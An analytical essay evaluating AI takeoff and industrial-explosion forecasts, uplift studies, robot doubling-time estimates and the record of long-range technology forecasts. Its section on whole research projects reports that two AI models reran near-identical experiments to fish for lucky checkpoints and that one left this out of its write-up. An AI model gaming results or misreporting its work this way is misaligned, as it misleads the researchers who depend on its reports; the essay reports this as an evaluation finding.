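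d + 0.9d + 0.81d + … = d / (1 − 0.9) = 10d

Today's horizon, H₀, does not appear in this sum. With d at 3.6 months, the horizon becomes infinite after 36 months whether AI can now do tasks that take 27 hours or 27 seconds. titotal objected that the forecast was therefore largely insensitive to the measurements of AI ability on which it was supposedly based. The curve also fitted METR's earlier measurements poorly when run backwards, and a graph the team used to publicise it did not match the curve in the code. titotal also argued that many different curves fit so few data points and that people should not base major decisions on any of them.

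Lifland accepted several of the errors, including the one about the graph, and revised the model. But he defended the accelerating curve, arguing that going from one-year to two-year tasks probably requires fewer new skills than going from one-day to two-day tasks. He also argued that if AI will ever be able to do tasks of any length, its horizon must become infinite at some finite level of ability, and a steady exponential never becomes infinite. He thought a rough model was better than none.

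Lifland's argument is good evidence that the curve eventually bends upwards, but it doesn't establish when the bend begins or how sharp it is. The 10% figure was a guess, and the forecast depends heavily on it. With the same starting point of 27 hours and a first doubling of 3.6 months, AI reaches a work-year in 17 months if each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, and in 29 months if each takes 10% more. It reaches a forty-year career in 25 months in the first case and 72 months in the second.

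In December 2025 the team replaced the old model with a larger one, the AI Futures Model, which follows AI through three stages.

- *Automating coding.* The model multiplies computing power by software efficiency to get effective compute, a single measure of the resources behind an AI. As effective compute rises, AI does a larger share of the coding, so the company gets through more experiments and its software improves faster. The stage ends with the Automated Coder. In its original form, the model used METR's time horizons to set how much effective compute that requires.
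- *Automating research taste.* AI now does the coding, but people still choose most of the experiments. AI's own taste improves with effective compute until it reaches the Superhuman AI Researcher, the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers working without AI.
- *The takeoff itself.* AI does all of the research, and what remains is the race in the table above. If taste improves quickly enough to outpace the growing difficulty of new ideas, progress accelerates towards superintelligence even without more chips. If it doesn't, progress depends on computing power and slows to match.

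METR's note counts 33 parameters in this model and singles out the one that sets whether each doubling of the time horizon takes less additional effective compute than the one before. Changing it can move the predicted arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. Titotal raised the same objection to an earlier model, and the team has since accepted much of it. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues listed disagreement over the accelerating trend among the "huge weaknesses" of relying on time horizons.

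They now prefer to extrapolate uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a worker or a research programme. Their simplest version assumes that (uplift − 1) doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo puts the present uplift for coders at AI companies at 2, the doubling time at 5 months and the uplift of an Automated Coder at 20. The quantity therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the Automated Coder's arrival in May 2028. The method's weak point is the estimate of present uplift, because a lower value means more doublings are needed. Kokotajlo treats 1.04 as roughly a lower bound, and starting there with the other numbers unchanged moves the date to the spring of 2030.

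METR's own model has only eight parameters. In it, AI can do a fraction f of research tasks, people do the rest, and the people are always the bottleneck. Labour productivity is then multiplied by 1/(1 − f), so it doubles when half the tasks are automated and rises a hundredfold when 99% are. The note puts f at 25% to 50% in January 2026. By design, the model leaves out full automation, improvements in research taste and any acceleration in the time horizon. Even so, the median simulation passes 99% automation in 2032.

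The early-2030s date depends surprisingly little on the feedback loop, so it supports the scenarios less strongly than it seems to, even though the assumptions behind it were chosen to be cautious. With the note's values, the effect of software on its own growth through extra labour has an exponent of at most 0.23, while β is at least 0.3, so progress would slow down in every simulation if chips and staff stopped growing. A rough calculation suggests that steady growth at the initial rate is enough to produce the 2032 date. In the note, software improves fivefold a year at the start and computing power grows 2.6-fold, so effective compute grows 13-fold. At the midpoint of the note's assumptions, going from 37.5% to 99% automation takes about a two-million-fold increase in effective compute. At a steady 13-fold a year, that takes less than six years and ends in late 2031.

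The result therefore depends on present trends in chips and software continuing, and on the assumed link between effective compute and the share of research AI can do. The note's author describes the inputs as educated guesses and acknowledges that this link is one of the main uncertainties. The author also suspects that any reasonable model will put superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or someone deliberately slows it. That may well be right, but the models resemble each other partly because the same small group of people built them from the same components, so their agreement doesn't amount to several independent forecasts.

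### Whether progress has already sped up

If AI's contribution to AI research had begun to matter, AI ability should be rising faster than before. In April 2026, the research group Epoch AI tested for this in *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?*, using four measures of ability: its own general index, METR's time horizon, a combined mathematics score and a machine-learning test called WeirdML. It fitted eight kinds of curve to each, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date. To avoid rewarding curves that merely fit the past, it repeatedly fitted the curves to earlier data and scored their predictions for the following six months.

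Progress had accelerated on three of the four measures, all but WeirdML. Two straight lines fit those three best, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Reasoning models improved about two to three times as fast. Several other curves fit nearly as well, so Epoch AI could not settle on a growth rate.

The acceleration is real, but it fits a change of training method in 2024 better than a feedback loop. A new method can steepen the trend once, whereas a feedback loop should keep steepening it. The three measures also come mostly from mathematics and programming, where companies can train models very effectively because a computer can check the answers. Epoch AI warns that progress in other areas may not have sped up as much.

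### How much AI helps the people who use it

Uplift experiments bear more directly on whether AI speeds up AI research, since they measure whether it makes technical work faster. METR ran the best-known one between February and June 2025. Sixteen experienced programmers listed tasks on open-source projects they already worked on, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The programmers thought AI had made them faster, and on average they overestimated its effect by about 40 percentage points.

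AI tools soon improved, so METR began a repeat in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported that tasks took 18% less time with AI among the ten developers who had also taken part in the original trial, and 4% less among the 47 newcomers. Neither result rules out zero effect. METR doesn't trust either result, because many developers had come to dislike working without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting any task that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 without it. The trial therefore missed many of the cases where AI helps most. Cutting pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably made this worse. Developers who ran several agents at once also found it hard to say how long a task had taken.

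The true effect was probably larger than the measured one, but the trial can't show how much larger. This problem will get worse as AI improves, because a randomised trial needs people willing to do half of their work without it.

Surveys avoid this problem, but the speedups people report can overstate how much AI helps. With AI, someone might spend an hour making a chart that would once have taken a week, and report an enormous speedup on something hardly worth doing. Between February and April 2026, METR asked 349 technical workers how AI had changed the value of their work as well as its speed. The median worker reported that AI made their work three times as fast and 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on how the question about value was worded.

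There are good reasons to think these figures are too high. Respondents put their gain for March 2025 at 1.3 times, but METR's trial from that period found a slowdown, though in a different group of people. METR's own staff, who know the trial well, reported the smallest gains of any group. METR also examined seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. It could inspect the published work of two, and both had overstated their gains. By contrast, the gains that Anthropic's employees report in its surveys grew from 1.25 times to 4 times in seven months. Lifland and colleagues use those surveys in their estimates but allow for some exaggeration.

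The feedback loop depends on the pace of research, which even a correct figure for worker productivity doesn't measure. With the labour exponents in METR's simpler model, doubling the productivity of all research staff speeds up research by only 9% to 27%, because experiments still have to wait for chips. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the pace of progress there has roughly doubled, which points to a stronger effect, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

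### Giving AI a whole research project

AI can help a researcher more easily than it can replace one. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, October 2026) reports a test by Epoch AI of whether models could carry out a complete research project, from the idea to the final result. Epoch AI asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 to invent a training method that would beat a strong existing one. Each model had 3,000 hours on graphics processors, the chips used for AI, and no internet access. Epoch AI then compared the results with a recent paper that neither model had seen, in which human researchers had a model learn from its own earlier mistakes.

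Fable 5's method brought no real improvement. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but it also made training much slower and seems to have copied earlier work. Owen and Bye lower that figure to 15% after accounting for the extra time and excluding gains that came from luck. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until one scored better by chance. Fable 5 wrote in its working notes that it was doing this "purely to fish for better checkpoints", while Sol didn't mention the reruns in its write-up.

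Two newer models had probably seen the paper in training. They did better but still failed to match it, so both having the idea and carrying it out were difficult.

The test covers a single invention, and it sets a high standard. The original project had succeeded, and researchers rarely publish the many projects that fail. A capable human team with the same budget might also have failed to match its result. But the misleading write-ups would count against AI even under a lower standard, because if people have to check every result, checking becomes the bottleneck. Under METR's formula, if people still have to do a tenth of the work, the gain in labour is at most tenfold, however fast the AI is.

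Kirgis and colleagues reached a similar result in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). They gave agents two research questions that human researchers had already answered in work not yet published. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected their results on both questions. In METR's November tests, according to Faisal, models tried to design AI evaluations that METR could use in its own work. METR's staff found none good enough to use, though the best had improved from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier to "borderline above" it. Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own office in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

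These tests are small, and a few months of progress could overturn any of their results. But in all of them, AI is further ahead in engineering than in deciding what is worth trying or whether a result is sound. In the AI Futures Model's terms, the evidence for automating coding is now fairly strong, while the case for automating research taste still rests mainly on extrapolation. *AI 2027* allows only a few months in 2027 between automating coding and automating research taste.

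## Checking the physical side: automated design and robots that build robots

Even an AI that had taken over its own research would need machines to do physical work. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo and colleagues, the United States and China set up special economic zones in 2028, where governments waive red tape and AI plans the factories. By the end of that year, the zones produce a million new robots a month. Most of the new capacity goes into building more capacity, and by early 2030 the robot economy has filled the zones and large parts of the ocean.

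In the slowdown ending, Kokotajlo and colleagues reason that since the United States builds about a million cars a month, converting a tenth of its car factories might yield 100,000 robots a month. OpenBrain starts on this in February 2028 and expects a million a month by the middle of the year, counting humanoids, self-driving vehicles and specialised factory equipment. Oddly, the robots arrive a little sooner in this ending than in the one where the companies race.

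Companies worldwide installed 542,076 industrial robots in 2024 and had about 4.7 million in use, according to *The Agentic Economy* (2026). A million robots a month would be 22 times the 2024 installation rate. To go from 100,000 a month to a million in four or five months, output would have to double more than three times, once every five or six weeks. Kokotajlo and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has converted assembly lines so quickly, but they think it plausible because superintelligences would tell each worker by phone which part to fit and would track every delivery.

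### Why faster design isn't enough

Someone has to design these robots first, and fast thinking should help most at this stage. Engineers design a machine, simulate it, build a prototype, test it, revise the design and repeat. Suppose each cycle takes twelve months, five of them for design. The table shows what happens if AI makes design ten times faster, and then if it also speeds up the other desk work and replaces half of the testing with simulation. The numbers are invented.

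| Stage | Months now | Faster design only | Faster desk work, half the testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Simulate | 1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Build | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Test | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Revise | 1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Total | 12 | 7.5 | 4.7 |

Making design ten times faster makes the whole loop only 1.6 times faster. Even instant design would leave seven months.

The last column is based on a reply Kokotajlo and colleagues give in a note. The AIs in their story still need real-world experiments, but far fewer than human roboticists would, because they have excellent simulations and good methods for applying the results to real machines. They also assume that several companies will have built large fleets of robots by 2027, which would supply much more data than engineers have ever had. On these assumptions, the loop takes 4.7 months, nearly two thirds of which is spent building the prototype.

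Building several prototypes at once can reduce the number of rounds of prototyping a team needs, though each prototype still takes as long to arrive. If a team used to need four rounds and now needs two, development falls from 48 months to 9.4, a fivefold gain. This works best when the designers can guess which variants are worth building. It doesn't help with a fault that shows up only after they have fixed another one. Some tests also take a fixed time. To check that a joint survives 5,000 hours of use, engineers have to run it for about seven months, unless they have a shorter, harsher test that they trust.

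AI could therefore make engineering several times faster, but it is hard to see how it would reach the hundredfold speedups that *AI 2027* projects for AI research. Once a robot has been designed, it also still has to be manufactured in large numbers.

### How quickly robots could double

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar estimated how fast machines could multiply in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which they present as a rough research note. Forethought is a research group that studies how the world might change with advanced AI. They expect the industrial explosion to start after the one in AI ability and to go more slowly at first, partly because companies would need years to make millions of copies of even a perfect robot. They divide the process into three stages:

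- *AI-directed human labour.* People still do the physical work, but AI watches through phones or other sensors and tells them what to do.
- *Fully autonomous robot factories.* Robots and other machines replace the workers and can build more of themselves. No single robot has to copy itself, as long as all the factories together can make every part they need.
- *Nanotechnology.* Very small machines build things much faster than large ones can, as bacteria reproduce faster than animals.

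Davidson and Hadshar estimate that AI direction could raise physical output about tenfold before robots matter much. They multiply three gains. Workers become about twice as productive, since the best in a firm already produce 1.5 to 2 times the average. Better organisation triples output, which is the gap between top firms and average ones. Office workers moving into manual jobs double it again. The product is 12, which they round down to ten.

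This estimate is probably too high. Workers at the best firms are productive partly because the firms are well run, so multiplying the first two gains counts some of the benefit twice. The calculation also leaves out equipment. Doubling the number of workers at a steel mill that already runs near its limit won't double its output, however good their instructions are.

For the robot factories, Davidson and Hadshar estimate the robot doubling time, which is how long a stock of robots and other automated machinery takes to double. The most recent doubling of the world's robots took six years. Davidson and Hadshar use two methods to estimate how long a doubling would take with today's hardware if AI could control machines as well as people control their bodies.

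One method compares the value of a factory with what it makes in a year. A factory worth $1 billion that produces $1 billion of new equipment a year could in principle duplicate itself in a year. American manufacturers produced $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 using $5.4 trillion of physical capital, so

5.4 ÷ 2.6 ≈ 2.1 years.

(Davidson and Hadshar write "bn" for both figures, but they must mean trillions. The official statistics behind *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*, a technical post on the same subject, give about $27 trillion of private plant and equipment for the whole American economy. The slip doesn't affect the ratio.)

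They then lengthen the doubling time slightly, because complex factories often take more than a year to build. The ratio also leaves out human labour, which is roughly half the cost of making equipment, but they expect running factories day and night to more than make up for this. Finally, they think very capable AI managers could cut the time by a factor of two to four, from 2.1 years to between six months and a year.

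The other method asks how soon a humanoid robot would earn back its own cost. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works around the clock does three times the hours, and they assume that good AI control makes it twice as productive as the average worker:

$40,000 × 3 × 2 = $240,000 a year.

At a price of $100,000, the robot pays for itself in five months. A similar calculation in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives six months.

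Davidson and Hadshar think a doubling time of five months is too optimistic. The price of a robot today includes only a small share of the cost of the factory, because the owner spreads that cost over perhaps ten years. If robots have to double in two years, the new factories must pay for themselves in two years, which makes that part of the price five times as high. Even if the factory accounted for the whole price, the robot would cost $500,000 and earn $480,000 in two years, so a doubling time of about two years is affordable. Doubling in five months would be unaffordable and would also require builders to finish factories in weeks. These corrections raise the estimated doubling time to one to two years. Removing the cost of human planning and design, which they suppose might be half the cost of a robot, brings the estimate back to about a year or less.

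Both methods give a doubling time of roughly one year, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because both rely on generous guesses about how much AI management helps. The note also gives the doubling time as "on the order of a year" in its main text but "a few years" at the end of the appendix that derives it. Solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have all doubled about every two years when demand was high. This may be the note's best evidence because it doesn't depend on assumptions about AI.

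A more serious problem with the payback method is that a robot can earn $240,000 a year only while human labour is scarce. Once tens of millions of robots compete for the same work, its price will fall. A short payback means investors would want to buy robots, but mines, power stations and chip factories may still be unable to supply what is needed to build them.

### Tracing every input

In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder deals with this problem by following physical inputs through the whole economy. Binder trained as a physicist and works at Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder. He uses the US government's input-output tables, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. An aluminium smelter, for example, needs certain amounts of ore, electricity and machining for each dollar of metal it produces. Companion tables record the buildings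 and equipment each industry holds. Binder then replaces the workers with robots and computer chips, which the economy also has to make.

The mathematics comes from John von Neumann, who worked out how fast an economy can grow if it makes all its own inputs and reinvests everything. With a single industry, the formula is

g = (1 − a − d) / k

where g is the yearly growth rate, a is the share of output used up as materials, d is the share needed to replace worn-out equipment, and k is the value of equipment required for each dollar of yearly output. If a is 0.5, d is 0.05 and k is 0.75, then g is 0.6. The doubling time is 0.693/g, or about 14 months. (The 0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2.)

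The quantities a, d and k become tables of numbers when there are hundreds of industries. A computer then searches for the mix of industries that lets them all grow at the same rate, as fast as possible. That mix contains far more machinery and metal, and far fewer shops and hospitals, than today's economy.

*The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*, the first in Binder's technical series, shows how the answer changes as he adds more realistic conditions. It covers 398 industries, and the doubling times below are calculated from its growth rates.

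| Assumptions | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour, factories used as much as now | 0.61 | 14 months |
| Robots and chips have a cost | 0.56 | 15 months |
| Factories also run at emergency rates, with little downtime | 0.79 | 11 months |
| Building delays and costlier mining and energy | 0.59 | 14 months |
| People also consume part of the output | 0.32 | 26 months |

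The cost of robots hardly affects how fast the economy grows. Binder assumes a $30,000 robot that replaces labour at $30 an hour around the clock, and so pays for itself in six weeks. The economy still takes about a year to double, because growth has to wait for buildings, power stations and heavy machinery. Payback times are therefore a poor guide to growth.

The last row depends on how much people choose to save, which Binder can't derive from the tables. In a simpler example from his August 2026 article, an economy that reinvests half its output doubles every 20 months. He thinks countries and companies would reinvest more than half, because any that didn't would soon fall behind.

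Binder's estimate conservatively assumes production methods from 2017 and no inventions other than the AI and robots needed to replace workers. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* finds that existing methods alone could allow faster growth, for instance by removing everything in factories that is there only for people. But the tables might not show a shortage of something specific. One reader of the technical series argued that advanced chips would be the bottleneck, because their supply chain is complex and slow to expand. Binder replied that chips are a small share of the equipment required, and that producers can make up for long waits by starting more factories, though he conceded that he hadn't investigated this in detail.

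The yearly doubling also applies to an economy that has already reorganised to grow. Today's economy mostly makes consumer goods and services, and has little spare capacity to build the machines that build machines. Binder models this change in *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2*, using energy output to measure the economy's size. In the model, machinery production doubles within months, but energy output takes about four years to double because power stations need so much equipment and the sector is already large. The next doubling of energy output takes only about two years.

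This makes the robot numbers in *AI 2027* look fast but not absurd. In the race ending, robot production runs at a million a month and doubles yearly, so the total passes 20 million around the end of 2029, two years after superintelligence arrives. In Binder's model, reaching the same number takes about four years from full automation. Kokotajlo and colleagues expect their zones to gain a lot at first by buying from the human economy and stripping it for equipment. Binder tested the effect of stripping equipment and found that it brings the doubling of energy output forward by a few months at most, because people are still using most of the existing equipment and much of the rest of the country's wealth is housing. The faster pace in *AI 2027* therefore has to come from better technology, which Binder deliberately leaves out.

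### From a doubling time to a date

Davidson and Hadshar's estimates and Binder's all start when AI can do the work that people do. None of them includes a date for that, which a reader would need to know what to expect by 2033. Binder writes that current systems are "not close to AGI" and that he has tried to automate his own job without success. A forum user who reposted *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026), a podcast interview with Binder, fairly commented that his analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but give very little indication of how likely it is. Economists who build growth models broadly accept the conditional claim that growth would speed up greatly if AI could do this work. Trammell and Korinek (2023) reviewed the models in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* and found that fully automating production would greatly raise growth in nearly all of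 them, even without automated research.

Suppose companies have one million capable robots in 2029, meaning robots that can do most factory and construction work. The number would reach 16 million in 2033 if it doubled every year, or 4 million if it doubled every two years. The next table also shows a later start and the six-year doubling time of recent history.

| First million robots | Doubling yearly | Doubling every two years | Doubling every six years |
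|---|---|---|---|
| 2029 | 16 million in 2033 | 4 million | 1.6 million |
| 2031 | 4 million in 2033 | 2 million | 1.3 million |

Starting two years later reduces the 2033 figure as much as lengthening the doubling time from one year to two. Forecasters have studied the doubling time closely, but the start date matters just as much for the early 2030s, and it depends on robots that can't yet do most of this work.

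In Binder's calculations, each robot does the work of about four full-time people because it hardly ever stops. Sixteen million robots would then replace 64 million workers, and 4 million would replace 16 million. The American labour force is about 165 million. So even people who accept the whole argument can forecast either a transformed economy or a very successful new industry in the early 2030s, depending on small differences in their assumptions.

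Another way to check a forecast's dates is to use Binder's transition model, in which American energy output doubles about four years after AGI arrives. The doubling would come around the start of 2032 if AGI arrived at the end of 2027, as in *AI 2027*, and in 2035 if it arrived in 2031. Superhuman designs might shorten the interval, but it would be longer if the objections below are right.

### Reasons it might go more slowly

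Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made the best-known case for slow adoption in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. Like Sarma and colleagues, they distinguish inventing a capability from using it, and they expect adoption to take decades even if AI methods improve very quickly. Companies have to reorganise their work around a new technology, and where mistakes are dangerous they also have to collect evidence that it is safe. This applies especially to robots, which can injure people and need real-world testing.

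Binder's main reply is that AGI would spread more like skilled workers arriving in a country than like cars or trains. A company has to redesign itself to benefit from electric motors, but it can give a competent new employee an existing job. He adds that generative AI has already spread faster than the personal computer or the internet did. Investors could also build new factories designed for robots and leave the old firms to catch up or close, so adoption wouldn't have to wait for cautious managers.

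He is less convincing when he calls a few years of adoption a "rounding error" next to the uncertainty over whether AGI arrives in 2030 or 2050. He is right if the question is whether an industrial explosion will ever happen, but a four-year delay matters to someone judging a scenario set in 2028 to 2033, because it is most of that period.

Construction delays have a similar effect. Most large factories take one to two years to build, though Tesla built its Shanghai plant in 168 days. In Binder's model, if people save half their income and new equipment takes half a year on average to come into use, energy output first doubles after 4.3 years. With a full year's delay, it takes 5.8 years. But the model doesn't include planning disputes or court cases, which can take longer than the building work.

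Slow construction may also hold back AI itself. *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, on Astral Codex Ten, describes the sceptics' argument that if better AI needs many more chips, and chips need new factories, each improvement in AI has to wait for a round of construction and the takeoff lasts decades. The AI 2027 scenario avoids this only because its AIs get more out of the chips they already have. The robot dates therefore depend even more on the dispute about computing power in AI research.

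Some tasks may also resist automation. Binder argues that this matters less than people think. By the same arithmetic as in METR's model of AI research, if humans must still do one task in twenty, production can grow twentyfold before it runs short of people, provided the freed workers move to that task. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, give a more general formula. If people must do a fraction f of all tasks, and machines do the rest at almost no cost, output rises by a factor of

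f^((1 − ρ)/ρ).

Here ρ is a negative number that measures how well one task can substitute for another. The more negative it is, the harder substitution becomes and the worse the bottlenecks are. Binder's twentyfold figure matches the extreme case, in which tasks cannot substitute for each other at all.

| Tasks left to people | Growth in output, extreme case | Growth in output, ρ = −2 |
|---|---|---|
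| 25% | 4-fold | 8-fold |
| 10% | 10-fold | 32-fold |
| 5% | 20-fold | 89-fold |

These are large gains, and Erdil and Besiroglu regard even ρ = −2 as pessimistic. But the formula gives the total gain without saying how long it takes. A 32-fold increase over ten years is growth of 41% a year, while the same increase over forty years is 9% a year. The formula also assumes that people whose jobs are automated can do whatever work is left, so a former accountant might have to repair power lines.

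The economists Jones and Tonetti show how much the pace of automation matters. In their model, machines gradually take over most tasks, but the remaining tasks are "weak links" that limit total output. Output is only 4% higher in 2040 than without the acceleration, and 19% higher in 2060. They warn that these numbers are very preliminary, partly because they used ChatGPT to estimate how fast automation proceeds. Their result is compatible with Binder's because he asks what happens after machines can do nearly everything, and their modeled economy takes decades to reach that point.

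Binder accepts that governments will slow things down too, but thinks they can't stop an industrial explosion. Binder argues that if one American state bans robot factories, its neighbours will take the business, and that a country that refuses the technology will fall behind its rivals. Erdil and Besiroglu reach a similar view from history. England banned the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers during the Industrial Revolution, but people smuggled out machines and blueprints, and Parliament had abandoned the bans by the 1840s. Erdil and Besiroglu expect control of AI to resemble nuclear arms control, which has been imperfect, more than the regulation of nuclear power, which has been very effective at preventing construction.

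The English example supports a scenario's general direction better than its dates, because the bans failed over about sixty years. A large factory is also much easier to find than a smuggled blueprint, and it needs land, permits and a grid connection. Rules that held back construction for ten years would not prevent an industrial explosion this century, but they would make every robot date in *AI 2027* wrong.

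Erdil and Besiroglu considered nine such objections and judged most of them unlikely to prevent explosive growth, which they define as world output rising at least 30% above its previous peak in a single year. They take slow automation more seriously than most of the other objections, but think it could stretch the process over thirty or forty years at most. They think physical limits are distant, since the sunlight reaching the Earth would allow energy use to grow about a thousandfold. They also point out that China's economy grew by about 15% in its best years without AI. Yet they put the chance of widespread automation followed by explosive growth by 2100 at only about even. Several unlikely obstacles can add up to a substantial risk, and nobody has tested the growth models in conditions like these.

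### What economists expect if AI advances quickly

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed economists, AI experts from companies and policy institutes, members of the public, and superforecasters, who are people with a proven record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments. To separate AI progress from its economic effects, respondents forecast the American economy first overall and then assuming each of three levels of AI progress by 2030. In the "rapid" case, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks, as cheaply and reliably as a person, and robots can help in any home or factory in the world. Economists gave this a 14% chance on average, and superforecasters 12.6%.

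| Group | Yearly growth in 2045–49, overall forecast | If AI progress is rapid | Range if rapid (10% to 90%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% | 1.0% to 7.0% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 5.3% | 2.3% to 9.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% | 1.0% to 7.0% |
| General public | 2.8% | 4.5% | 2.5% to 7.1% |

An economy that grows 3.5% a year doubles in 20 years, while Binder's doubles in about one. The economists' most common reason was slow adoption, and they often cited electricity, cars and personal computers as examples. They also mentioned shortages of energy and chips, an ageing population and trade wars.

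Part of the gap comes from definitions. Machines that beat people at most tasks still leave some tasks to people, and those can matter a lot, according to the weak-links argument. Binder also measures physical output and declines to convert it into gross domestic product (GDP), which counts goods at their prices, because goods would become so cheap that the figure would mean little. An economy could make a hundred times as many machines while GDP rose much less.

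These differences don't seem large enough to explain it all. The forecasts in the table are for fifteen to twenty years after AI has surpassed people at most tasks, so a delay of a few years can't account for growth of 3.5%. The economists must expect barriers that last for decades, or must doubt that the remaining tasks will ever be automated cheaply. They may also be staying close to historical growth rates out of habit, since no rich country has ever grown nearly as fast as Binder describes. That habit has served forecasters well, but in the rapid scenario one of the main causes of those rates, the limit on the supply of workers, has begun to disappear.

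Better evidence about AI progress might not resolve experts' disagreement about the long-run economy. Karger and colleagues found that different views of what very capable AI would do to the economy explained more of this disagreement than different views of how fast AI would improve.

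## How well long-range technology forecasts have done

People have published dated predictions about technology for more than a century, and many of the dates have passed. Their record provides a base rate for forecasts of this general kind and shows which parts tend to go wrong, though it can't settle whether AI will take over AI research in 2028. But published hit rates range from under 10% to over 80%, and much of that range comes from how people grade the predictions.

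### How to grade an old forecast

To grade a forecast from an old book, a grader has to turn it into a claim with a date, decide what would count as its coming true, and find out what happened. The grader should then compare the score with what someone could have achieved without special insight. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) examined past forecasting exercises for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), which relies on long-range forecasts when it makes grants. He concluded that it is difficult to learn much from these exercises, because nearly all of them fail at one or more of these steps.

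Vague wording is the most obvious problem. Anyone can check a 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000. It is harder to judge a 1964 forecast that a central data store "with wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. Early computer networks arguably provided this in time if wide access means thousands of people, but the forecast was decades too early if it means billions.

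Old forecasts also rarely come with probabilities, so a grader can't check their calibration. And a high score may only mean that the predictions were easy, like Muehlhauser's example of a forecast that the world will have more than 5 billion people in ten years. A poll of educated people taken when the forecasts were made would show which ones were easy, but such polls seldom exist.

Forgotten failures make a forecaster's record look better than it is. Dan Luu points out in *Futurist predictions* that a person who makes 500 predictions and gets 20 right has an accuracy of 4%, but still has 20 successes to advertise in the next book. Important technologies that nobody predicted also go uncounted in studies that start from a list of predictions.

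Accuracy scores also depend on who grades the predictions. The entrepreneur Peter Diamandis credited the futurist Ray Kurzweil with 86% accuracy, counting 127 of 147 predictions as correct or nearly so. Luu graded the list that Diamandis's article cited and got 7%.

### Four large studies

Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, assessed a list of a hundred innovations from *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by Kahn, the founder of scenario planning, and Anthony Wiener. The book had called them very likely before the end of the century. Eight judges with scientific and industrial backgrounds rated each prediction on a five-point scale, from a remarkable prediction that had come true to "What were they thinking?" On average, they rated about 45 as good predictions that had come true. They gave some of their highest ratings to the widespread use of computers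 in business and satellite broadcasts direct to people's homes, and some of their lowest to human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining.

Kahn and Wiener did not state a probability for each innovation, but Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, worked out roughly what they must have meant. They wrote that some responsible person would call each innovation very likely, and that they themselves would probably agree in 90% to 95% of cases. They also gave a separate list of 25 "less likely" innovations at even odds, give or take a factor of five, which allows chances as high as 83%. The main hundred should therefore have been above 83%. If Kahn and Wiener gave each a 90% chance and 45 came true, their Brier score was

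0.45 × 0.01 + 0.55 × 0.81 = 0.45.

They would have scored 0.25 by answering 50% to everything.

*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) graded about 300 forecasts on whether the date was right. The error could be up to 30% of the time between the forecast and the predicted date, so an event predicted in 1990 for 2000 had to happen between 1997 and 2003. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) applied the same rule to forecasts of ten years or more, and included economics, population and natural resources as well as technology. Mullins's team extracted 769 forecasts from 16 reports and could establish what had happened for 435.

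In *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, Kott and Perconti (2018) evaluated 81 predictions about land warfare in 2020 from works written in the 1990s, one of them a novel. Ten senior US Army scientists judged whether each predicted technology existed yet, and could give partial credit.

| Study | Forecasts graded | Years ahead | What counted as correct | Share correct |
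|---|---|---|---|---|
| Albright | 100 | Up to 33 | Judges agreed, on average, that it had happened | About 45% |
| Fye and colleagues | About 300 | 1 to 10 | It happened close to the predicted year | 38% to 39% |
| Fye and colleagues | (same study) | 11 or more | It happened close to the predicted year | 14% |
| Mullins | 435 | 10 or more | It happened close to the predicted year | 35% |
| Kott and Perconti | 81 | 20 to 30 | A working system existed somewhere | 76% |

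The gap between 14% and 76% mostly reflects different grading criteria. Kott and Perconti accepted a technology if any country had a tested system, if a company offered one for sale, or if anyone was using one experimentally. A technology that arrived ten years early still counted. This was sensible, since armies may not buy a new weapon until they need it, and Kott and Perconti wanted to grade the technology separately from the politics. But under this rule, seven of the nine assessors gave full marks to the prediction that a robotic ground vehicle would serve as a scout, and one working model would have been enough. The robot chapters of *AI 2027* predict a million robots a month, but they would pass the same test if a single company had built one very capable humanoid.

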